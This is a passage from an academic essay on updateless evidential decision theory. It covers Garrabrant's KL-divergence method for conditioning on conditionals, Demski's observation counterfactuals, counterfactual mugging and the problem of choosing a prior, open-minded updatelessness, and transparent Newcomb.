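Garrabrant (2017), in *Conditioning on Conditionals*, looks for a different way to condition. He considers an agent with a prior P over observations, acts and utilities. She doesn't want to update on observation o, but she does want to suppose that she does act a if she observes o. He proposes that she move to a new distribution Q in which the probability of a given o is 1 and which otherwise stays as close to P as possible. His measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

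D(P‖Q) = Σᵢ P(i) · log(P(i)/Q(i))

The sum runs over all the possibilities i. It is zero when P and Q are the same, and it is infinite when Q gives probability zero to something that P allows. D(P‖Q) and D(Q‖P) are generally different numbers, so "as close as possible" can mean several things. Garrabrant lists three:

- Q minimises D(Q‖P) among the distributions with Q(a | o) = 1.
- Q minimises D(P‖Q) among those with Q(a | o) = x, in the limit as x goes to 1.
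- Q minimises D(P‖Q) among those with Q(o and not a) = x, in the limit as x goes to 0.

The limits are there because D(P‖Q) would be infinite at the end point itself. All three give ordinary conditioning when the agent conditions on an event. To compare them on a conditional, Garrabrant takes two observations and two acts, independent and equally likely, and supposes that the agent does a₁ if she observes o₁:

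| World | Prior | Minimising D(Q‖P), or limit on Q(o and not a) | Limit on Q(a given o) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o₁, a₁ | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| o₁, a₂ | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| o₂, a₁ | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| o₂, a₂ | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Probability of o₁ | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The third column again uses the material conditional, which removes one world and shares its probability among the other three. In the last column, all of that probability goes to the other world with the same observation. Garrabrant thinks this is more natural, because the agent's choice of act shouldn't change the probability of o₁.

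The difference comes from the weights in the divergence. Either version splits into a part that compares how likely P and Q make each observation and a part that compares their probabilities for the acts given each observation. In D(P‖Q), the weights in the second part are the prior probabilities of the observations, which do not depend on Q. Minimizing the divergence subject to Q(a | o) = x therefore leaves the probabilities of the observations unchanged. In D(Q‖P), the weights come from Q itself. If P was unsure of the act after o, making Q certain of it increases the divergence, and making o less likely under Q reduces that increase.

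Garrabrant also argues that D(Q‖P) is the wrong direction, because one normally varies the second term of a KL divergence, not the first. He reads the limit on Q(a | o) as conditioning on the conditional itself, and the limit on Q(o and not a) as conditioning on an implication. Eva and colleagues also prefer to minimise D(P‖Q), but only when the learner is less than certain of the conditional. When the learner is certain of it, they keep the material conditional. So their learner keeps the same probability of rain after hearing that rain makes drinks 99.9% unlikely, but lowers it after hearing that rain rules drinks out.

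An example in Vandenburgh's *Learning as Hypothesis Testing* supports Garrabrant's preference. Someone learns that a fair die always lands on 3 if it lands on an odd number. Conditioning on the material conditional removes 1 and 5 and gives probability 1/4 to each of 2, 3, 4 and 6. Vandenburgh points out that no six-sided die could behave like this. A die with a 3 on each of its odd faces would show 3 half the time and each even number a sixth of the time. The limit on Q(a | o) gives these same probabilities.

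A related debate concerns Bas van Fraassen's example of a soldier, Judy Benjamin, who is lost somewhere on a map of four equal quarters, two in Red Territory and two in Blue. A radio message tells her that if she is in Red, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in the Second Company area. Minimising D(Q‖P) lowers her probability of being in Red from 50% to about 47%, although nothing in the message seems to bear on that. Douven and Romeijn's *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem* (2009) uses Jeffrey's generalisation of conditioning, which keeps Red at 50%. Grove and Halpern's *Probability Update* (1997) defends plain conditioning, which they think also agrees with intuition here. But Judy can condition on the message only if her probabilities cover messages as well as places, so this answer too requires her to start with a richer prior.

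### Conditioning on the conditional

With Garrabrant's preferred method, the agent in the Happy Dance keeps the probability of the money at 50% and sets the probability of dancing, given the money, to 1 or to 0. The policy of dancing has an expected value of $450 and the policy of not dancing has $500, so she doesn't dance. For the woman with the umbrella, taking it only under a dark sky is once more the best policy, with an expected utility of −1.4.

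The method works by guaranteeing condition (a) from the previous section, since every observation keeps its prior probability whatever the agent supposes about her acts. In Garrabrant's set-up, a single agent makes a single choice, so condition (b) holds as well. The agent therefore avoids updating but still does what she would have done if she had updated.

That is a serious loss in transparent Newcomb, where the agent can see a million dollars in one box and a thousand in the other, and the predictor put the million there only if she would take that box alone on seeing it. She sets the probability of taking one box, given that she sees the million, to 1, but this does not make the million more likely. Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whenever the million is there, so she takes both. The method fails in the same way with the donor who rewards dancers. It uses only the numbers in the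 table, so it gives $450 and $500 whichever story is true, and under the donor it leads her to the policy that is worth $200.

Garrabrant suggested a way around the difficulty. If the predictor works by simulating the agent, there are two instances of her, one in front of the boxes and one in the simulation. She could condition on the conditional holding for both. What the simulated instance does on seeing a full box then affects how likely the real one is to see a full box. He found this unsatisfying because the agent has to know in advance where all her copies are.

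Causal theories run into the same problem. In a discussion under Demski's post, one commenter expected an updateless causal agent to start from a causal model in which some nodes are marked as hers, and to pick the best function from what she knows at those nodes to what she does there. She would take one box if the marked nodes included the predictor's simulation of her, and both boxes if they included nothing inside the predictor. Demski replied that marking the nodes is only part of the difficulty. A strategy prescribes different acts in different worlds, so supposing that she follows it isn't the same as setting a node to a fixed value. The natural alternative is to change the probabilities of her acts given their causes, which here is Garrabrant's method again.

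### Observation counterfactuals

Demski's post presents another idea from Garrabrant, that the agent should assign probabilities to statements about what her code does on different inputs, whether or not she receives them. These statements are called observation counterfactuals. Demski writes M ◻→ H for "on seeing the money, she would dance". Unlike the material conditional, this statement can be false when M is false. The only rule he gives for it is that if M ◻→ H and M are both true, then H is true.

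The row for "no money" now divides in two, and the lottery and the donor no longer look alike:

| World | Lottery | Donor |
|---|---|---|
| Money, and she would dance | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Money, and she would not | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| No money, but she would dance | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| No money, and she would not | 0.1 | 0.4 |

M ◻→ H is now an event, so the agent can condition on it in the ordinary way. Under the lottery, this leaves a probability of 0.4 on worlds with money and 0.4 on worlds without. The probability of money stays at 50%, and she refuses to dance because dancing is worth $450 and refusing is worth $500. Under the donor, it leaves 0.4 on worlds with money and 0.1 on worlds without, and she dances because dancing is worth $720 and refusing is worth $200. In transparent Newcomb she takes one box, provided her prior makes the million more likely in worlds where she would take only the full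 box.

The obvious complaint is that the last two rows play the same role as the earlier hand-made policy variable. Demski mostly concedes this, saying that it is unclear where the agent's beliefs about these correlations come from, which leaves the counterfactuals almost as mysterious as a list of probabilities given each policy. His one rule limits the overall share of dancers to between 40% and 90%, because the people who got no money must divide somehow into dancers and others. The rule allows any share in that range, and the best policy changes from dancing to not dancing as the share rises past about 78%. Demski still thinks the proposal explains something about the structure of the reasoning. It does give the agent an account of what kind of fact a policy is, though not of how that fact bears on the money. The commenter suspected that, on closer examination, the proposal would turn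 out to duplicate causal reasoning.

Demski's later post *CDT=EDT=UDT* returns to the question with an agent that plays transparent Newcomb many times against a perfect predictor and learns from experience. The agent sees a full box only on rounds when it goes on to take one box, so it becomes almost certain that it one-boxes when it sees a full box. This happens even if its code would normally take both boxes and it has one-boxed only in rare experiments. The rounds that would correct the belief never occur, so the agent does not learn its observation counterfactuals from experience.

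But a program can also obtain them by running itself on the input "the box is full" and recording what it does. It can also notice that it never saw a full box on rounds when its code would have taken both boxes. Demski thought that these two kinds of data might be enough to learn the missing correlations. He couldn't combine them into a working algorithm, and he has since written that he no longer endorses the direction of that post, though he stands by most of its specific observations. The method is also better suited to decisions the agent has already made, because an agent that runs itself on the input it is deliberating about only starts the same deliberation again.

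### Would she expect to dance?

A commenter raised a different objection to the Happy Dance example. An updateless agent will presumably never do the dance, so the commenter asked why she starts out giving 80% probability to dancing if the money comes. If she knew herself better, the example might no longer work.

Demski admitted that he hadn't thought of this when he wrote the post, and offered several replies, along with doubts about each. The simplest is that an agent who learns from experience should come to predict her own acts well, but an updateless agent keeps her prior, which may be wrong about her. He didn't find this very satisfying, because being wrong about oneself seems a particularly bad way to fail. One could try to build a prior that rules out such errors, possibly using a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that correctly answers questions about what any program is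 likely to output, including programs that consult the device.

The material conditional still causes trouble when her prior agrees with what she does, because her expectation can be self-fulfilling. If she is 99% sure that she would dance, dancing is worth about $448 and refusing about $10, since refusal rules out nearly every world with money in it, so she dances. If she is 99% sure that she would not dance, refusing is worth about $497 and dancing about $9, so she refuses. Demski calls these two outcomes fixed points. The original 80% is not one, because an agent who starts there dances every time. With these utilities, she dances whenever she gives dancing a probability above about 54%.

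She could then choose the best fixed point, in which she doesn't dance and expects $500. Demski replied that this vindicates the post, because to compare fixed points she has to ask what would happen if she had a different prior, and she can't get that from a single probability distribution over acts and outcomes. He also conjectured that the material conditional would cause another problem even with this repair.

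In the umbrella example, if the woman is sure that she takes the umbrella under a dark sky, the material conditional recommends leaving it at home, because conditioning on that policy makes dark skies unlikely. If she is sure that she leaves it, the material conditional recommends taking it, for the same reason. Provided that she is sure of leaving it under a clear sky, the only fixed point, where her expectation matches her choice, is to take it on about 91% of dark mornings. At that rate the two policies have equal expected utility. She then goes without it on the other 9%, and her true average utility is −1.6, when she could have had −1.4.

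Demski also has doubts about selecting fixed points that don't depend on the material conditional. If a predictor consults the same reflective oracle as the agent, choosing a fixed point gives her some control over the prediction. But a predictor might recompute the oracle's answers in a slightly different way, and then her choice might not affect the prediction. It is also unclear what a policy would be if she observed the oracle's answers.

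His most radical suggestion is that an agent shouldn't have any probability distribution over her own acts. Deciding would then mean constructing the fixed point, with nothing left to decide afterwards. He hasn't worked this out. He regards the Happy Dance as a warning about how not to define updateless decision theory, but he would change his mind if someone proved that, with self-reference handled properly, the material conditional agrees with the other ways of conditioning on a policy.

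## Counterfactual mugging and the choice of prior

Even an agent who can condition on her own policy gets different answers from different priors. A clear example comes from Vladimir Nesov's LessWrong post *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). A predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it gives her $10,000 if it predicts that she would have paid on tails, and nothing otherwise. Omega explains these rules to her and tells her that the coin landed tails. She knows that it never lies and that it predicts her choices correctly. She will never meet it again, and she had not heard of the game before, so she could not commit to a choice in advance.

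If she updates on the news, tails has probability 1. Paying leaves her $100 poorer and refusing costs her nothing, so under ordinary EDT she refuses. The LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* gives the same verdict for CDT. Under updateless EDT she compares the policy of paying when asked with the policy of refusing, and uses the probabilities from before the toss:

V(pay) = 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

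V(refuse) = 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $0 = $0

So she pays, even though she already knows that the coin landed tails. Her policy does not affect how the coin lands, but what she receives on heads depends on whether her policy is to pay on tails.

To get these figures, she must condition on an observation counterfactual, namely what she would do if asked. Suppose she is initially 50% sure that she would pay, whichever way the coin falls, so she expects $5,000 on heads. Garrabrant's method of conditioning on the conditional changes what she does on tails but not what she expects on heads. Paying is then worth $2,500 − $50 = $2,450 and refusing is worth $2,500. Conditioning on the material conditional instead gives $3,300 for paying and about $3,333 for refusing. With either method she refuses, just as she would if she had updated.

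### How probable heads has to be

Let h be the prior probability of heads. Then

V(pay) = h × $10,000 − (1 − h) × $100

which is positive when 10,100 × h > 100, or h > 1/101. She therefore pays if her prior gives heads a little under 1% or more. With a coin that she thought 95% likely to land tails, paying would still be worth $500 − $95 = $405. In general, if the predictor asks for c and offers R, the threshold is c/(c + R), so it rises to a half when the two sums are equal.

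The predictor needn't be perfect either. Suppose it predicts payers and refusers correctly with the same probability r. On heads, a payer receives the $10,000 with probability r and a refuser with probability 1 − r, so with a fair coin, paying is better whenever r exceeds 50.5%.

The honesty of the person asking matters more. Suppose that swindlers also tell this story when there is no coin and no reward. Each genuine request has an equally probable counterpart in which the coin lands heads and someone whose policy is to pay receives $10,000, but a swindler's request has no such counterpart. She should pay only if more than one request in a hundred is genuine. If a stranger in the street asks for $100 on these grounds, the probability that the request is genuine is well below that.

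When h is zero, V(pay) is −$100 and the agent refuses. An agent whose prior already includes the fact that the coin landed tails is in this position, so updateless EDT and updating EDT agree in this case. The rule for rating policies is the same whether the agent pays or refuses, and the choice differs only because of whether the prior includes the fact that the coin landed tails.

### Which beliefs to judge from

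In counterfactual mugging, the agent learns the rules and the result of the coin flip in the same conversation, so she never knows the rules while being unsure of the coin. A prior of 50% still looks obvious because the coin is fair. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) points out that readers are extrapolating this prior. Although they can take the description of Newcomb's problem at face value, here they have to remove part of what the agent knows. Doing this in general requires a rule for how much to remove.

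One rule is to use as the prior the beliefs the agent had when she came into existence. An artificial agent would then pay if its makers finished it the day before the toss, and refuse if they finished it the day after and told it the result. Schwarz raises a related worry about designing a robot to have rational beliefs. The designers' best choice depends on what they happen to know, and he asks why their limited information should affect which design is best. The rule is worse for people, since a newborn has hardly any beliefs and a child has many foolish ones.

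She could instead use the beliefs she held when she adopted the theory, a moment that Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) call "time 0" in *Open-minded updatelessness*. There is a good reason for this rule. When she adopts the theory, a policy of paying on coins whose results she doesn't know has positive expected value by her current beliefs, while a policy of paying on a coin she already knows landed tails just loses $100. But whether she pays then depends on when she adopted the theory. If two people have always had the same evidence, but one adopted the theory on Monday and the other on Friday, only the first pays on a coin whose result they both learned on Wednesday.

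Meacham preferred a third prior, the one she ought to have if she had no evidence at all. Schwarz describes something similar for judging beliefs, a rational "ur-prior" that contains no contingent information. This removes dates from the matter, and she pays on every fair coin, including those whose results she has known all her life. If the three priors otherwise make heads 50% likely, they compare as follows:

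| When she learned that the coin landed tails | Beliefs at creation | Beliefs at adoption | Ignorance prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her makers built it in | refuses | refuses | pays |
| Between creation and adoption | pays | refuses | pays |
| After adoption | pays | pays | pays |

The trouble with the ignorance prior is that nobody has shown it is unique. Suppose an agent knows only that a cube's side is between 0 and 2 centimetres. If she spreads her probability evenly over lengths, the side has a 1/2 chance of being under 1 centimetre. If she spreads it evenly over volumes, the chance is 1/8. Nesov's threshold is so low that most sensible ignorance priors would lead to the same choice about his coin, but they could easily lead to different choices when the reward is closer to the payment.

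A subjective Bayesian, who holds that any coherent set of beliefs is a permissible starting point, might answer that each agent has the prior she has. Lopez-Wild (2026) argues in *Testing for Priors* that even in ordinary statistics, people are often uncertain which prior best represents their beliefs, and offers a method for finding suitable priors based on the mathematical theory of randomness. Statisticians can often tolerate some uncertainty about the prior, because the posteriors from different priors tend to converge as data come in. Under updateless EDT, an agent never replaces her prior with a posterior, so an initial disagreement can be permanent.

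### The case for paying

Nesov argues that she should pay because she would have committed to paying if she could. Before the toss, she would gladly have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 to a third party if she refused, and it seems odd that the lack of a contract should change what is rational. A commenter under his post imagines the predictor telling her instead that it would have given her $10,000, but that it had simulated asking her for $100 and she had refused. She would then wish she were the sort of person who pays, and someone who wants to be that sort of person has to pay when asked.

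Another commenter objected that the two visits are no longer equally likely, since the predictor has already said which one this is. I think the objection is right about the earlier commenter's picture, because wishing to be a payer makes sense for coins whose results she doesn't know yet, but she knows the result of this one. The case also differs from Newcomb's problem and the desert traveller's, where people who follow the plan end up better off than those who don't. Here, among the people the predictor asks for money, every payer is $100 poorer than every refuser. The payers do better only on an average that includes people who saw heads.

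Nesov stipulated that the coin is deterministic, so that it lands tails in practically every branch of a quantum multiverse and nobody anywhere collects the $10,000. This leaves only the average under her prior.

A second argument is based on consistency over time. An updating agent who expects such offers would rewrite her decision procedure so that she paid, and a procedure that recommends its own replacement looks defective. The argument is strongest for future offers. By itself it gives her no reason to pay on a coin whose result she knew before she thought of rewriting her procedure, so it favours the beliefs she held when she adopted the new procedure over an ignorance prior. Demski adds that nobody has proved that updateless agents would not modify themselves. He calls this a conjecture and doubts that it holds for an agent with a broad prior full of nonsense.

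The same inconsistency gives an updating agent a reason to avoid information, as it did in Newcomb's problem. If she could authorise the payment while the coin was still covered, she would pay up to $4,950 not to see it first, because she would refuse after seeing tails and the predictor would foresee that. An updateless agent loses nothing by looking. Yudkowsky argued more generally, in a comment on Martín Soto's post *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), that updateless agents have no reason to fear information or refuse to learn, because what they learn doesn't stop them from coordinating with their counterfactual selves.

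Some people would pay the $100 because they care about the version of themselves who saw heads. But an agent who cares only about what happens in the actual world seems coherent, and this argument gives her no reason to pay. Because Nesov's coin is deterministic, one can't reply to her that the other version exists somewhere.

An updating agent can still have reason to pay if the predictor forecasts by running a conscious simulation of her. The simulation hears the request on heads and the real person hears it on tails, so an agent who hears it can't tell which she is. If she gives probability s to being the simulation, and wants the real person to have the money, paying is worth s × $10,000 − (1 − s) × $100. She therefore pays if s is above 1/101, the same threshold as before. As with Neal's argument about Newcomb's problem, the conclusion no longer follows if the predictor needs no conscious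 simulation.

In a symmetric version of the game, the predictor asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and then gives the agent $10,000 if she would also have paid on the other result. Someone who pays on both results gets $9,900 for certain, and someone who refuses on both gets nothing. An updating evidential agent would probably pay, because paying on heads is evidence that she would have paid on tails. Paying is worthwhile if it raises that probability by more than one percentage point. The case therefore counts against agents who treat their two choices as independent, which evidential agents seldom do.

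### The case for refusing

The case for refusing is that she knows the coin landed tails and that paying will leave her $100 worse off than refusing. Nothing she does will bring about the world in which she collects. Nesov himself wrote that all that stands between the predictor and her money is her "ritual of cognition", and someone who refuses will say that she has no reason to keep up a ritual that costs $100.

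Those who favor paying can give Meacham's reply, that rating the act by the agent's current beliefs assumes the theory in dispute. The reply is fair, but those who favor refusing can object that rating it by the prior also assumes a disputed theory. Neither side has an argument that the other must accept, because they agree about every fact in the story, including what the agent would have wanted before the toss. They disagree about whether she has any reason now to follow a plan that she never made, judged by beliefs she may never have held.

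Raising the stakes makes paying harder to accept. One commenter under *Counterfactual Mugging* imagined that on heads the predictor would have explained how to build a safe and friendly artificial intelligence, and that on tails it asks the agent to murder fifteen people. Some commenters said they would do it. Another answered that anyone who seems to be in this situation has more likely gone insane, and a third said the same of anyone who seems to have met Omega at all. The insanity objection is legitimate under updateless EDT because the prior includes worlds where the offer is a delusion, and a policy of killing whenever one seems to hear the offer applies in those worlds too. This objection doesn't help in a world where such predictors are common and well documented, and there the theory does recommend the murders if the reward is large enough.

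Everyday cases that resemble counterfactual mugging are usually easier, for reasons that have little to do with updatelessness. In another commenter's example, a prize company arrives with the last two tickets in a draw, one of which must win $10,000. The agent is out, so her friend Bob buys one for her with his own $100, and it loses. Most people would pay Bob back, but the agent has ordinary reasons to do so, since she has a friendship to keep up and may want Bob to do the same again. Bob would also presumably have given her the winnings whether or not she was the sort to repay him.

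Repetition has a similar effect. A comment under Nesov's post describes an older version of the problem, which the philosopher Kenny Easwaran reported in 2007. A traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god each day, and the god rewards those who would have given the beggar a coin. A traveller who gives today can expect that she would also give tomorrow, when she may meet the god, so giving can be rational under an updating theory. Nesov ruled this out by making his offer a one-time event.

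### Possibilities the prior left out

All three candidate priors also face the problem that the agent may never have thought of the game. Macé and colleagues use "awareness growth" to mean becoming aware that something is possible, as distinct from learning that it is true. They worry that an early AI system might bind itself to a policy before thinking of some important possibility, because the first party to commit often wins a conflict.

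The example is a game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each can swerve or dare. Alice plays against a predictor that moves first. A normal predictor forecasts how she would respond if it dared, then dares if she would swerve and swerves if she would dare. Her utility is 0 if she dares and it swerves, −1 if she swerves and it dares, and −10 if they crash. If all predictors are normal, her best policy is to dare whatever the predictor does, which makes them swerve.

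Now suppose that, with prior probability c, the other driver is a "crazy" predictor that always dares. Always daring is worth −10c to Alice, and swerving when the other driver dares is worth −1, so she should swerve if c is greater than 1/10.

Suppose also that Alice chose her policy before she had ever thought of crazy predictors. She thinks of them only when she sees the other driver dare, which she had thought impossible. A closed-minded updateless agent ignores the new possibility and crashes. Macé and colleagues reject this response, and also note that a closed-minded plan can fail to give any guidance, for example if the agent discovers a rule that forbids the planned act. An open-minded agent instead asks what prior she should have had at time 0 if she had known about crazy predictors, and adopts the best policy by that prior. If she settles on c = 1/2, she compares −5 with −1 and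 swerves.

This is still not updating. If she settles on c = 5%, she compares −0.5 with −1 and dares, even though she is heading for a crash, since a normal predictor would have swerved. An agent who updated would swerve no matter how small c had been.

If Nesov's agent is open-minded, she can pay in a coin-toss game she had never imagined. She adds the game to her prior, with heads at 50%, and uses that prior to evaluate her policies. To do this, she has to treat the rules of the game as a new possibility and the result of the toss as evidence, although the predictor told her both at once. This distinction is easy to make with a coin. It is harder for Alice, because seeing the other driver dare made her think of crazy predictors. She must now decide how likely she should have thought they were, without letting what she saw influence her.

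Reverse Bayesianism, one proposal for revising a prior, keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities. It would keep heads and tails equally likely in Nesov's game, but it doesn't determine how probable the new possibility should be, which is all Alice needs to know. Macé and colleagues also cite arguments by Anna Mahtani, and by Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, that reverse Bayesianism can't be a general rule, because thinking of a new possibility may affect the relative probabilities of the old ones.

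An open-minded agent can also be manipulated. A normal predictor that knows Alice will swerve once she thinks of crazy predictors can dare in order to make her think of them. She then gets −1, where a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. Macé and colleagues describe a variant in which the agent goes back to her old policy whenever revising it would make her exploitable. This version of Alice crashes into every crazy predictor she meets, so with c = 1/2 she loses 5 on average. They show that no agent can always avoid both problems, and they prefer the exploitable version because it follows the policy that is best under the prior she now endorses.

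### Priors that are too broad

A prior that includes every possibility creates the opposite difficulty. One of the first comments on Nesov's post introduced "No-mega", a predictor that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose the agent will meet No-mega with probability p and otherwise play Nesov's game. Paying is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and refusing p × $10,000, so she should pay only if p is below about 33%. (A commenter who made the payment a tenth of the reward got a threshold of 9/29, about 31%.)

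The agent can't dismiss No-mega as irrelevant because she has met Omega, since that would be updating, which the theory doesn't allow. A better reply is that a prior that allows for No-mega also allows for a predictor that rewards payers in the same way, and she has no reason to think one more likely than the other. Their effects on expected utility then cancel, so whether she should pay depends only on Nesov's game. This works only if her prior is symmetrical between the two predictors.

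Demski's version, Lizard World, supposes that it isn't. The agent's prior gives a 50% chance to Earth and a 50% chance to a world run by lizards who reward anyone whose policy elsewhere is to update. If she will face Nesov's game on Earth, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $4,950, so she refuses to pay if the lizards offer more than $4,950. She still refuses after decades on Earth without seeing a lizard, because she never updates on the fact that she is on Earth.

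Demski argues that an agent has to start with a broad prior to learn what sort of world she is in, and that a broad prior will contain something like the lizards. People who say that an updateless agent pays in counterfactual mugging assume that nothing else in her prior bears on the choice, which Demski considers a large assumption.

In Demski's other example, the predictor comes back every week and always cites the same coin toss. On tails it asks the agent for $100 each time, and on heads it would have brought her $10,000 each time. If each dollar is worth the same to her however much she has, the calculation is the same every week, so she pays forever. After a hundred weeks she has paid $10,000 for the sake of a world she has known all along is not actual. Demski expects that many readers who would pay once would be unwilling to continue by then, and that even more would be unwilling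 if the predictor used a digit of π instead of a coin.

Demski offers a condition called Eventual Learning, under which the agent always judges policies from the beliefs she held at some earlier time, and that earlier time keeps moving forward without limit. For instance, she might always judge from the beliefs she held at half her present age. She would then pay on a fresh coin, because her younger self didn't know the result. She would stop paying on the old coin once her younger self had also heard the result, and she would stop worrying about lizards in the same way. But she would no longer be consistent over time, and would sometimes want to bind herself. Demski uses the condition to show what an agent who never updates has to give up, and doesn't claim that rationality requires it.

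He also considers treating the prior as the outcome of a bargain between possible worlds. In his toy case the predictor makes its offer five times on a single toss, and the agent starts with $500. She chooses how often to pay so as to maximise the product of her final wealth on heads and on tails:

| Times she pays | Wealth on heads | Wealth on tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
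| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

She pays twice and then stops, which may be close to what many people would be inclined to do. But the result depends on the assumption that each side would have nothing if the bargaining failed. If each would keep its $500, the tails side would lose from any deal, so it would reject them all. Demski concedes that the side that pays gets nothing in return, and suggests that the payment would have to be part of some larger bargain that he hasn't worked out.

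In the second half of the post, Demski argues with an imaginary critic who says that an agent has no choice but to trust her own prior. Demski asks the critic to suppose that people are building an AI to act on the human prior and have narrowed that prior down to two candidates, but can't tell which is right. The critic agrees that the AI should find out which is right and act on it, instead of giving both equal weight forever. Demski replies that people are likewise still working out which prior they endorse, so they should revise it as they learn more, even if they are updateless about coins.

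This extends open-mindedness beyond new possibilities. One of the proposal's original authors, commenting under Demski's post, said they had meant it to cover revision through "philosophy" as well, meaning reflection on how to set priors, and that this might lead to an objective prior if there is one. A reviewer there argued instead that an agent should stick to her prior about physical facts but learn about logical ones. The reviewer expects this to imply something like Eventual Learning but has not yet given a proof.

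Demski judges an ordinary coin partly by frequencies. He regards a toss as fair if he can naturally see it as one of a series that comes up heads about half the time, with no other pattern he could exploit. By that standard, Nesov's agent should give heads 50% no matter when she was born or adopted the theory. This standard doesn't help with Lizard World, which belongs to no series.

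## Transparent Newcomb and observations the policy rules out

In counterfactual mugging, the coin alone determines whether the predictor asks for money, so the agent's policy doesn't affect how likely the request is. In transparent Newcomb, her policy does affect what she sees. She looks into two glass boxes, one small and one large, and then takes either the large one alone or both. The small box holds $1,000. The large box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected her to take only the large box on seeing it full, and nothing if it expected her to take both. The predictor is right 99% of the time about people of either kind.

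### Four policies

She might see two things, and she has two possible acts after each, so there are four policies:

| If the large box is full | If it is empty | Chance that it is full | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| take it alone | take both | 99% | $990,010 |
| take it alone | take it alone | 99% | $990,000 |
| take both | take both | 1% | $11,000 |
| take both | take it alone | 1% | $10,010 |

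The top figure is 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000, and the figure for always taking both boxes is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000. Under updateless EDT she adopts the first policy, so she takes only the large box if it is full, and takes both if the predictor has mistakenly left it empty. Nearly all the value comes from what she would do in front of a full box. The first policy beats always taking both whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds about 50.03%.

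To get these figures, she has to condition on what she would do on seeing a full box, since with Garrabrant's method she would take both. Yudkowsky and Soares get nearly the same figures for functional decision theory, in which the agent supposes that her decision procedure returns a certain act for a certain input, and they rate one output at a time. If q is her prior probability of taking both boxes on seeing the large one empty, then taking a full box alone is worth $990,000 + $10q, and taking both is worth $10,010 + $990q. The first is larger by at least $979,010 whatever q is, so in this problem she takes the full box alone whether she rates single outputs or whole policies.

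The best policy depends on the rule for filling the large box, which many descriptions of the problem leave open. If the predictor fills it only when it expects her to take that box alone whatever she sees, the first policy is worth $10,990, and the best policy is to take the large box alone in every case, for $990,000. If the predictor instead fills it when it expects her to take the large box alone on seeing it empty, the best policy is the fourth, worth 0.99 × $1,001,000 = $990,990. One time in a hundred, an agent with this policy finds the large box empty, leaves the $1,000, and gets nothing.

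### Deciding after looking

An evidential agent who updates looks into the large box before choosing. If she sees the million, she conditions on it being there, and the predictor's accuracy no longer affects her calculation. Taking both boxes is worth $1,001,000 and taking one is worth $1,000,000. If she sees that the box is empty, taking both is worth $1,000 and taking one is worth nothing. She takes both boxes either way, as a causal agent would, and so she follows the third policy. The predictor usually foresees this, so she usually finds the large box empty. If the large box were opaque, she would take only that box.

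People who favour one box in the standard problem often don't notice that EDT gives a different answer when both boxes are transparent. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz reports that few of the one-boxers in a class he taught were evidentialists. Many of the one-boxers had argued that committing to one box makes it likely that the million is there, and after some discussion they agreed that this reasoning also favours one box in the transparent case.

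Schwarz accepts that an agent who learns of the problem before the forecast should bind herself to take one box if she can. But binding, in the sense he borrows from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, turns her later self into an automaton that carries out the plan. When the time comes, she takes one box without deciding to, and he thinks nobody could rationally decide to at that point. Under updateless EDT, she needs no binding and takes one box because the best policy prescribes it.

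### A predictor that is never wrong

As the predictor's accuracy rises to 100%, the values of the four policies go to $1,000,000, $1,000,000, $1,000 and $0. Under the last two, she would take both boxes if she saw the large one full, so at 100% accuracy a full box has probability zero. The values of these policies are still defined as long as her prior gives the policies themselves some probability, because V(π) is an average over the worlds in which she has policy π, and the large box is empty in all of them. When she groups these worlds by observation, the full box has weight zero and its term drops out of the sum.

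To rate taking both boxes after seeing the million, an agent who updates needs the probability of each outcome given that the box is full and she takes both. Calculating this means dividing by the probability that the box is full and she takes both, which is zero if the predictor is perfect. Taking both is worth $1,001,000 at any accuracy short of 100%, but at 100% its expected value is undefined, while taking one box is still worth $1,000,000. If she may choose only among acts with a defined expected value, she takes one box and gets the million, but only because taking both has been excluded as undefined.

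Acting at random now and then does not restore the missing value. As Demski observes in *CDT=EDT=UDT*, the predictor also foresees the random acts, so the agent never takes both boxes in front of a real full one. (Agents that learn from experience have further trouble with this, since they never see the case that would teach them.)

Updateless EDT has a smaller gap. The first two policies are both worth exactly $1,000,000, because under either one she never sees an empty box, so the theory doesn't settle what she would do if she saw one. If the predictor has a tiny error rate, the tie breaks in favour of taking both boxes if she sees the large one empty. If she instead has a small doubt about the rule, and thinks the predictor might be filling the box according to what she would do on seeing it empty, the tie breaks in favour of taking only the large box whatever she sees. So it isn't enough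 to say that nothing is ever quite certain, because the answer depends on what she is uncertain about.

### Seeing what one's policy excludes

Suppose an agent intends to take both boxes, is certain that the predictor never errs, and then sees a million dollars in the large box. Her prior gave this combination probability zero, so she can't update by conditioning on it. The natural conclusion, which most people would draw at once, is that she was wrong to be certain about the predictor. If she stays certain, she has to conclude that she will take only the large box after all, even though nothing seems to stop her from taking both.

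Defenders of updateless theories often reply that the question is about the agent's policy, which specifies an action for every observation, including those she will never make. The predictor responds to the action the policy specifies for a full box, so it makes sense to ask what she does on seeing one, even if that action ensures that she never sees one. Yudkowsky and Soares describe their agent similarly. When she stands in front of a full box and imagines taking both boxes, she imagines a situation in which she probably sees an empty box.

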